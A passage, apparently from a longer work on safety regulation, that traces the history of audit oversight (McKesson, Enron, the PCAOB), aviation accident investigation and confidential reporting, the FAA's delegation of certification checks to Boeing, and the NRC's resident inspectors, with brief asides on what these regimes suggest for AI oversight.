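The 4.6% depends on every invoice having the same chance of selection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices are false, and the manager who supplies the files removes 40 of the false ones. The auditor then draws from 960 invoices, 10 of them false, and a random sample of 60 will miss all 10 a little over half the time. If the manager removes all 50, the auditor will find none, even by reading every file supplied. In either case, when the sample finds no errors, the working papers record 60 invoices checked and no errors, just as they would if nothing had been removed, so the auditor cannot tell from the sample that the 4.6% no longer applies.

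Advance notice can do similar damage if the company uses it to repair or replace the records it expects the auditor to request. Auditors protect themselves by choosing their samples from a complete list and testing whether it is complete, for example by looking for gaps in the invoice numbers. They also trace suppliers' bills or bank statements back to the ledger, because no sample of ledger entries can reveal a debt that nobody entered.

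### McKesson and Robbins

Random selection does not help if the false records look perfect. The president of McKesson and Robbins, a large American drug wholesaler, was Philip Musica, a convicted swindler who called himself F. Donald Coster. With three brothers who also used false names, he invented a trade in crude drugs, complete with purchase orders, shipping notices and customers' accounts. The fraud was exposed in December 1938, after the company's treasurer, rather than its auditors, began asking about the drug stocks. About $19 million of the company's reported $87 million in assets did not exist. Roughly $10 million of this was recorded as stock and $9 million as debts owed by customers.

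Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years. Its staff compared invoices with ledgers, and the two matched because the same people had written both. Counting a client's stock and writing to its customers were not yet standard practice in American audits, and the auditors had largely accepted management's word that the goods were there.

In 1939 the accountants' institute told its members to observe stock counts and to ask customers directly to confirm what they owed. The SEC held hearings, reported in 1940 that the auditors had not been vigilant enough, and let the profession keep writing audit procedures. The change took months, whereas the coal inspectors' recommendations had waited for years, partly because the profession could impose it on its own members and had reason to fear that the SEC would otherwise write the rules. Letters to customers might not have caught Musica, because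 one of his brothers ran an office that sent out correspondence for a trading firm that did no trade. Faking a stock count in front of an auditor would have been much harder, because Musica would have had to fill a warehouse with drugs.

### Peer review, Enron and the Act of 2002

The new procedures improved the evidence that auditors collected, but the company being audited still pays the fee and can hire another firm the next year, so an auditor who challenges the accounts risks losing the client. The investors who rely on the audit opinion do not choose the auditor directly and seldom know whether the work was good.

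After congressional criticism in the 1970s, the profession set up its own system of review. From 1977, firms that joined a section of the accountants' institute had another firm review their work every three years, and a board of respected outsiders oversaw the reviews. The largest firms mostly reviewed each other, and none ever failed a review. The board depended on the profession for money, and in 2000 the section declined to pay for a special review of whether firms obeyed the independence rules.

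Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, used partnerships that it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and another $27 million for other services. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a specialist in Andersen's standards group, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen therefore knew enough to worry about Enron's accounts, but it kept that knowledge inside the firm.

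In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Within weeks, Deloitte & Touche completed its peer review of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave the firm a clean report. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but the firm had stopped auditing public companies long before.

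Even so, reform was in some doubt in Congress until WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, revealed a misstatement of $3.8 billion in late June 2002. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. The Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, made the lead partner rotate off an account after five years, and gave a committee of directors independent of management the power to hire and pay the auditor. It also required top executives to certify the accounts personally and auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the safeguards meant to keep its figures accurate.

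The Act ended the profession's control of its own inspection by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation under the SEC, much like FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI testing body. It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. Public companies and brokers finance it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold money the way the profession did in 2000.

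### Why companies still pay their auditors

Congress left the client-pays system in place, and there are serious arguments for it. A large audit firm relies on its reputation to attract thousands of clients, so it should lose more by approving one set of false accounts than it could gain from one fee. Investors can also sue it. Companies may be more open with an auditor they have chosen, and an auditor who returns each year learns where problems tend to occur in the business. Someone has to pay the auditors, and a government that appointed them all could underfund them or steer them away from its allies.

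Andersen's collapse can support either side of this argument. The firm lost everything when its reputation failed, as the defenders would predict, but only after investors had lost their savings. The risk of collapse had not restrained the partners in Houston, who got a very large part of their income from Enron even though it was a small part of Andersen's worldwide income. Independent committees now make the formal decision to hire auditors, in place of the managers whose figures are being checked. This addresses part of the problem, but the company still pays the auditors. Researchers later tried removing that payment link in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

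### What the PCAOB's inspectors count

PCAOB inspectors review audits after they are finished. They read the working papers, interview the audit staff and decide whether the evidence was good enough to support the audit opinion. They inspect firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. The firm has no influence over the choice, which avoids the weakness of letting the manager under examination supply the files.

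The headline figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, named after a part of the inspection report. It means that the auditor signed the opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence for it. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the results for 780 audits by 143 firms:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
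| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US networks (Big Four, BDO, Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with a yearly inspection | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller unaffiliated US firms | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The overall rate had been 46% in 2023. For the Big Four, Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in 2022 and 2023. Those four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

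These percentages do not estimate how many audits are bad. Inspectors look for trouble, so they probably select more weak audits than a random sample would contain, but they also miss problems because they examine only parts of each audit. A deficiency also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the profession's view, reports that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. All 312 were audits by the six largest networks, and firm-by-firm results in Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) imply that about 39 of them were deficient.

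One restatement from 39 deficient audits shows only the minimum harm, because inspectors usually cannot tell from the working papers whether a misstatement exists. As the PCAOB explains, only further work by the auditor can resolve the question. That work falls to the same firm that failed to gather the evidence, and it would rather not discover that it had approved false accounts. Inspections are useful for checking whether auditors did the work that standards require, but they do not establish whether investors received true figures.

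### Whether the improvement in 2025 was real

Opinions differ on the fall from 20% to 8% at the Big Four. EY, whose rate dropped from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff had earlier linked the 2024 improvement to more in-person work, more training for junior auditors and closer supervision, and such measures plausibly kept working.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the drop in the Big Four's rate, which would have been about 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. The article calculates odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the drop, and suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. The board dated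 all four reports the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates ran from May 21 to July 22, which could mean that some firms contested their results.

The author admits that this is speculation about a private process, and the odds are weaker evidence than they seem because such a calculation treats the audits as random draws from each year. Inspectors pick most of them for risk, so a change in what they considered risky could change the rate by itself. The figures for other firms also fit the theory poorly. The rate fell most steeply, from 52% to 18%, at yearly inspected firms outside the big networks, which have much less political influence than the Big Four, though general leniency could still explain that. The rate rose slightly at foreign members of the global networks, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the number of inspected audits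 with findings has risen since 2022 across the countries that international regulators survey. Inspectors still found fault with 66% of the audits of American brokerages that they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Sarbanes-Oxley makes drafts, firms' objections and any SEC review confidential. It also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Secrecy may encourage firms to cooperate, but it limits what the public can learn about the inspectors. The committees that hire auditors can learn more, because a firm may show a client what an earlier draft contained. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that the board was still working out what had produced the results.

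### The board after the attempt to abolish it

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB. The Senate removed the provision, but the SEC could change the board without Congress. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's chair left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's budget by 9%, and the staff shrank by about 5%. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before. By the following summer one large law firm was advising that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

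The new leadership has also begun to change the rules. In June 2026 Logothetis set out plans to revise the inspection program (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board proposed dropping parts of its 2024 standard on quality control, including a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August the board was preparing to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

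The SEC has proposed to exempt about 1,700 more companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the exemption would cover companies with less than $2 billion of publicly traded shares, up from $700 million, and every newly listed company for five years, even one worth more than $1 trillion. The accounting firms oppose the change and stand to lose more than $400 million in fees. The firms that know most about the value of the check therefore have a financial interest in keeping it, though that does not make them wrong.

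Even so, the PCAOB keeps its statutory powers to access audit firms' files, set standards and punish violations. Its compulsory funding protects it from the firms it inspects, but not from the SEC, which appoints its members. In November 2026 the board adopted a strategy to 2030, in which it promises to detect poor audits faster and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes financial harm. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, notes that the SEC must still approve the budget.

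## Aviation from 1926: accident investigation, confidential reports and delegated checks

Under a 1926 law, the US federal government began imposing binding rules on aviation by licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, half a century before it had a working system for collecting reports of near misses.

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. It instructed the secretary of commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, enforce air traffic rules and investigate accidents. Aviation's leaders asked for this law, whereas mine operators fought federal inspection. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, they believed that the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential until the government improved safety standards. Careful airlines had good reason to want rules for the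 others, since a crash anywhere frightened every airline's passengers. The first license went to William MacCracken, the official in charge of aviation. According to the FAA's *first pilots license*, he had offered it to Orville Wright, who declined because he no longer flew and saw no need for a federal license to show that he had been the first man to fly.

Congress could pass the Act without knowing much about aircraft because it left the technical standards to the department, which could revise them as it learned. Certification also gave officials information, because manufacturers that wanted approval had to show them evidence that their aircraft were sound. *Certified Safe* predicts that approval regulation would have the same effect in AI.

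### Investigators who do not write the rules

The department that investigated crashes also wrote the safety rules and ran the beacons and radio stations that pilots steered by, so an honest investigator might have to blame colleagues. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed US Senator Bronson Cutting. The department found fault mainly with the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. Congress set up an independent board of investigators in 1938, but President Franklin Roosevelt moved its work to a larger regulator two years later.

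Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and placed it inside the new Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. In 1974 Congress moved the board out of the department. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, legislators reasoned that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

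The NTSB's investigators can take and test wreckage and read an aircraft's flight-data and cockpit voice recorders. Airlines carry these recorders because regulators require them to, so some of the investigators' best evidence depends on another body's power to give orders. The board also uses specialists from the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, who know the aircraft but may have a stake in the result. They help gather facts but take no part in deciding the cause. Federal law bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions in suits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to cooperate.

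At the end of an investigation, the board states a probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a regulation. The Department of Transportation must respond to the recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them.

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* says the board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations across all forms of transport. Recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 that the board has closed, a better record than the coal inspectors of the 1940s had. For example, a missing lock ring caused a seaplane crash that killed ten people in 2022. The manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they disassemble the part, and the board closed the recommendation in April 2026.

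The 82% figure somewhat overstates the system's success. It leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the board can keep one open for years while the recipient refuses to act. At the end of 2025, 60 recommendations to the FAA were open with responses the board considered unacceptable. The board closed 15 other recommendations to the FAA that year, nine after acceptable action and six without it. The percentage also gives a rewritten manual the same weight as new equipment for every airliner in the country. The figures in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, probably because each is a running total, which would hide a bad year.

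The Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them* attributes most of the delays to money, politics and technology. The FAA generally has to weigh the cost of a new rule against its benefits. The board does not, so it can recommend whatever would be safest, and the FAA can reject the recommendation for reasons the board did not have to consider.

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Within six weeks the board issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the secretary of transportation acted on them immediately. The full investigation ended a year after the crash with 50 recommendations. Six months later the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps (Homendy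 (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). One recommendation was to equip aircraft to receive the position signals that others broadcast. According to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, simulations showed that this could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The House and Senate had each produced a bill but went into their August recess without agreeing on one.

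### A warning that reached only one airline

Accident investigators usually start work after people have died. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

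The United pilots had told their company, which had just started an internal reporting program, and United warned its other pilots. NASA's *ASRS* explains that there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines. United had also informed the FAA, but the agency said it did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. The regulator had held broad legal authority for decades but had no process for handling such a report.

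In the spring of 1975 the FAA opened a reporting program and promised not to punish people for what they reported. It attracted few reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces mistrust of the program partly to an earlier study of near collisions. Pilots and others who had contributed to that study believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. They also had reason to hesitate before admitting mistakes to the agency, because it could take away their licenses.

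The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researched human error in flight and had no power to punish anyone, to run the program. The FAA would fund it, and NASA would receive the reports and never reveal to the FAA who had sent them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to the project's first results in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

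Pilots' associations and other groups agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after the FAA made some changes, including removing every reference to individual airlines from the database. The system could show that a hazard existed, but the public could not use it to find out which airline was the most dangerous.

### What happens to a report

A copilot who realizes after landing that the crew flew below its assigned altitude can report it on a NASA form, putting a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. A screener at NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB. Both kinds also go to the FAA, and all are sent with the name attached.

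Otherwise the report goes to an analyst, often a former pilot or controller, who may phone the reporter to ask, for example, what distracted the crew. The analyst then date-stamps the strip and returns it, and NASA keeps no copy. The analyst also deletes the names of people and companies, and may change the airport to "ZZZ." If the report suggests an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever could fix it. Early alerts led one airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the system, recalls that reports that looked trivial on their own sometimes turned out to matter once analysts had read similar ones. He considered it essential to respond to reporters, because people stop volunteering information if they never see anyone use it.

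NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Slightly more than half of the reports came from airline and air taxi pilots and fewer than 3% from mechanics, so the system is much more likely to pick up confusion in the cockpit than maintenance mistakes.

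Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these reports. If reports about one runway double, pilots might be making twice as many errors there, or a newsletter might have reminded them to report. Like the NTSB, NASA has no authority to make anyone act on its alerts.

### How much immunity pilots need

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation if it learns about the same mistake from another source, such as a controller or a radar record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and must use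 the returned strip to prove that a report went to NASA within ten days.

The waiver had been wider in 1976, when one report protected everybody involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also thought the FAA learned little from the reports.

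Pilots' and controllers' groups replied that people would stop reporting. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, looked into the blocked cases and found that the FAA had lost about 28% of them because it had not queried NASA within the 45 days allowed. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. The two sides settled on the narrower waiver that applies today.

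Reporting grew from about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 32,000 a year by 1997, and recently the system has received more than 10,000 in a typical month. Growth in air traffic and electronic filing must account for some of that. The figures also cannot show what would have happened if Bond had abolished the waiver entirely, because pilots kept part of it. Reynard thought that a reporting system might conceivably work without a waiver of penalties, but never without a guarantee that nobody would use the reports themselves as evidence.

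Advocates of near-miss reporting for AI often cite this system, but its history complicates the case for putting insight first. Pilots value the waiver only because the FAA can suspend their licenses, so the authority that Congress created in 1926 helped bring in the reports of 1976. The waiver was probably not the main motive for most people, though, since only about 3% of reports in the late 1970s dealt with matters that the FAA might have punished.

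### Recorded flights and the fall in fatal crashes

NASA's system depends on somebody noticing a mistake and deciding to report it. From the 1990s, American airlines also began to download recorder data from ordinary flights and search it for problems such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. A single steep approach may mean that a pilot needs training, but if many crews fly steep approaches at the same airport, that suggests a problem with the procedure. The airlines usually agree with the pilots' union on who may identify a crew, and the FAA has promised not to use the data to punish anyone except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing.

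Many airlines also run their own reporting programs, in which pilots report their mistakes to a group drawn from the company, the union and the FAA. NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad, and that other airlines cannot learn from its findings unless it shares its data. Since 2007 the nonprofit research organization MITRE has pooled data from the airlines and the FAA, with identifying details removed, so analysts can look for hazards across the industry.

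Even so, pooled data do not guarantee that anyone will act. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the records and the authority to move the helicopter route, but had not moved it.

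The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is the main body that turns such data into safety measures. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed it in the late 1990s, after a White House commission had called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The team studied past crashes by type, listed measures that might have prevented them, estimated each measure's cost and how much risk it would remove, and persuaded its members to adopt the best ones. For crashes like TWA 514, these included cockpit equipment that warns crews of rising ground.

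The team says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Safety certainly improved, and from February 2009 until the Washington collision, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. The team's contribution is much harder to determine, because airlines were buying more reliable aircraft during the same years and no comparable group of American airlines went without the team's advice. The FAA also made the ground-warning equipment compulsory, so part of the voluntary program's success is due to a binding rule.

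The rarity of crashes makes it harder still to judge any single measure. Suppose a new procedure does nothing at all, and the kind of crash it targets happens on average twice in ten years. If such crashes occur independently, the chance of seeing none in the next ten years is

e⁻² ≈ 0.14

A useless procedure would therefore have about a one in seven chance of a perfect record over its first decade. This is why safety analysts rely heavily on near misses and recorded deviations, which happen often enough to count.

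National safety statistics for American airlines also leave out crashes of American-built aircraft flown by foreign airlines. Two such crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved a design that the FAA had approved without fully understanding it.

### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's work

A new airliner needs two approvals from the FAA. A type certificate covers the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A type certificate requires thousands of calculations and tests, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to check them all, so for decades it has delegated many of the checks to manufacturers' employees.

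Boeing proposed a plan listing the regulations a system had to meet and how the company would show that it met them. The FAA decided which parts to review itself. For the rest, a Boeing employee with delegated authority examined the test or calculation and approved it in the FAA's name. Until 2009, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they dealt with it directly. After that, Boeing ran an approved organization that selected and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, the organization had roughly 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

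The case for delegation resembles Colonel Carter's case for private auditors in 1933. The company already has the expertise, and duplicating it in government would be slow and expensive. Delegation also frees the regulator's specialists to concentrate on what is new or dangerous, and aviation grew much safer while the FAA was using delegation. But the FAA can reserve the dangerous items for its own specialists only if it knows which items those are, and it usually learns that from the manufacturer.

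### What the FAA was not told about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose back down. The version Boeing first described to the FAA would act only in unusual maneuvers at high speed and could move the surface by at most 0.6 degrees.

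In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that it also worked at low speeds, where it could move the surface by 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement, the software could repeat it. The software relied on a single sensor on the side of the nose. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force an aircraft that was flying normally toward the ground.

Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the officials who decided what airlines had to teach their pilots did not. These officials had agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manuals when they thought it would almost never operate, and Boeing did not correct them. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. Prosecutors tried one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

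Delegating checks to Boeing employees did not fill the gap. These employees owed a duty to the regulator but depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. Investigators for a House committee found that in 2015 one of them, an engineer, had asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off the software, but nobody passed the question to the FAA. In a Boeing survey the following year, 39% of respondents with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure.

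On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed another 157, bringing the total to 346. In both cases false sensor readings had triggered the software.

Ignorance explains the FAA's approval of the aircraft better than it explains the agency's response between the crashes. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to such a fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China, Europe and many other governments grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did on March 13. By then the FAA had the information and authority to act, but it had been too confident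 that pilots could handle the fault.

### The reform of 2020 and the missing bolts

Congress changed the certification law in December 2020. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more direct contact with the employees who carry out checks on its behalf. The FAA must now approve each employee who receives delegated authority and assign its own advisers to them, and managers who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. The FAA must also review new critical features itself before it can delegate checks on them. Manufacturers of large airliners must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any software that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

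These reforms mostly concerned design, but the next failure happened in a factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the panel during a repair without making the record that Boeing's procedures required, and somebody had closed it without the bolts.

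An inspector reading Boeing's removal records could not have found this fault, because there was no record of this removal. But Boeing had repeatedly broken the same procedure, and the NTSB named the FAA's weak surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

Taking the final check away from Boeing had not been enough either. The FAA had issued every airworthiness certificate for the 737 MAX since 2019, including the one for the aircraft that left the factory without its bolts. Wall panels hide many possible defects from an inspector looking over a finished aircraft.

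The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft, limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAXs a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. In a six-week audit, Boeing failed 33 of 89 production checks on the aircraft. Mike Whitaker, who then headed the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork and too little on inspection. He planned to raise the number of inspectors at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier from 24 to 55. The production limit probably mattered at least as much, because it tied Boeing's income to the FAA's opinion of its production quality.

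### The position in 2026

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks performing the final checks on new aircraft. Their inspectors reached similar findings, and on July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Alternating inspectors was a sensible test that regulators seldom run before they delegate. It could show that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's when they knew the FAA was comparing them, but not that either group would notice a missing bolt behind a panel. The FAA's current head, Bryan Bedford, said that government inspectors would now have more time to look for defects earlier in production, which is where the mistake on the Alaska aircraft happened.

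By that summer the FAA had also raised the production limit in steps to 47 a month. On October 20 it approved the largest version of the aircraft, the 737 MAX 10. That approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Congress had set them in 2022 in return for exempting the new model from a deadline for modern crew alerts. Within three years, airlines must fit their existing MAX aircraft with a further check on the sensor readings that wrongly activated the software in 2018 and 2019, and with a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Some aircraft may therefore fly without the changes until more than a decade after the Lion Air crash.

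Boeing has prepared another assembly line for the 737. In late November, it still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver any aircraft from that line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

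## Nuclear power from 1946: resident inspectors and industry peer review

The US government had been building reactors for more than a decade before it let private companies own them. Its scientists started the first one in Chicago in 1942, as part of the wartime bomb project, and in 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a virtual monopoly on the technology. Knowledge of reactors began inside the government, whereas officials had learned about railways and coal mines from the companies that ran them. The 1954 Act that opened the field to private companies also required them to obtain licenses.

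The AEC's experimental reactors had run well enough to give its staff confidence. But according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), those reactors offered little guidance on how radiation would affect a reactor's materials, how long its steel would last under stress, or how to limit people's exposure in a large accident. The AEC therefore wrote few universal standards and judged each application separately. A company first applied for a construction permit, which it could get before its design was final. Once it had built the plant, the AEC reviewed the safety case again and decided whether to grant an operating license. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, did its own review of each application.

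The two steps gave officials time to learn while the builders worked. They also meant that officials made the final safety decision after the company had spent most of its money.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The Act of 1954 told the AEC to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers, while continuing to make weapons. These duties soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex type than earlier applicants had proposed, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he intended to attend the groundbreaking.

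The governor of Michigan asked for the committee's report, and the AEC refused. In August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional." One commissioner in the majority said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important program. The reactor was built and licensed. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no dangerous release followed.

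The AEC had a warning from its own experts and full authority to refuse, but no reason to refuse that outweighed its other job of promoting nuclear power. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisory committee in law, making its reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to an accident insurance bill that the agency badly wanted.

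The same conflict damaged the agency again in 1971, after small-scale experiments raised doubts about the emergency systems for cooling a reactor that had lost its water. The AEC published interim requirements before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The hearings that followed took 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages, and exposed disagreement among the AEC's own scientists. Critics compared the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse.

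Congress divided the AEC in 1974, giving research and development to one agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened in January 1975. Safety was only part of the motive, as President Richard Nixon had asked for a reorganization after the Arab oil embargo, partly in the hope of licensing plants faster. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as NRC historians, nevertheless think the split made safety decisions harder to override.

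### Inspectors who stay at the plant

At first the NRC inspected plants from regional offices, as the AEC had. Inspectors spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing visits and writing them up, according to *Is It Working*, a report by Congress's auditors. In 1974 the AEC had begun a trial with two inspectors who lived near the reactors they covered. The NRC's commissioners reviewed the results in 1977, approved permanent posts and started with 20 sites.

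Every operating plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC has about 150 of them, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Federal rules give them unfettered access. They work without an escort and find documents themselves. The rules also forbid plant employees from warning one another that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to. This deals with the problem of advance notice that auditors face.

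A resident may begin the day in the control room, reading the operators' overnight log. If a backup pump needed two attempts to start, the inspector can walk to the pump, watch the repair, ask the mechanic what went wrong and look up whether the same fault has happened before. An auditor who comes once a year with a list of documents would probably never learn about the problem. Later the inspector might observe a safety test or read the plant's own list of faults to see whether managers have fixed those they promised to. Residents also hear complaints from workers, visit at night and on weekends, and give the agency its first account of any accident.

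When this arrangement began, Congress worried that one person could not be expert in everything from welding to radiation medicine, so the NRC kept specialists in its regional offices to make separate visits. Legislators also feared that daily contact with plant staff would make inspectors less objective, as critics later said of resident bank examiners. Residents can stay at a plant for at most seven years. The NRC also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships. The seven-year limit means that departing inspectors take years of knowledge about the plant with them. These rules are also only partly effective, because inspectors usually live in the same communities as the people they inspect.

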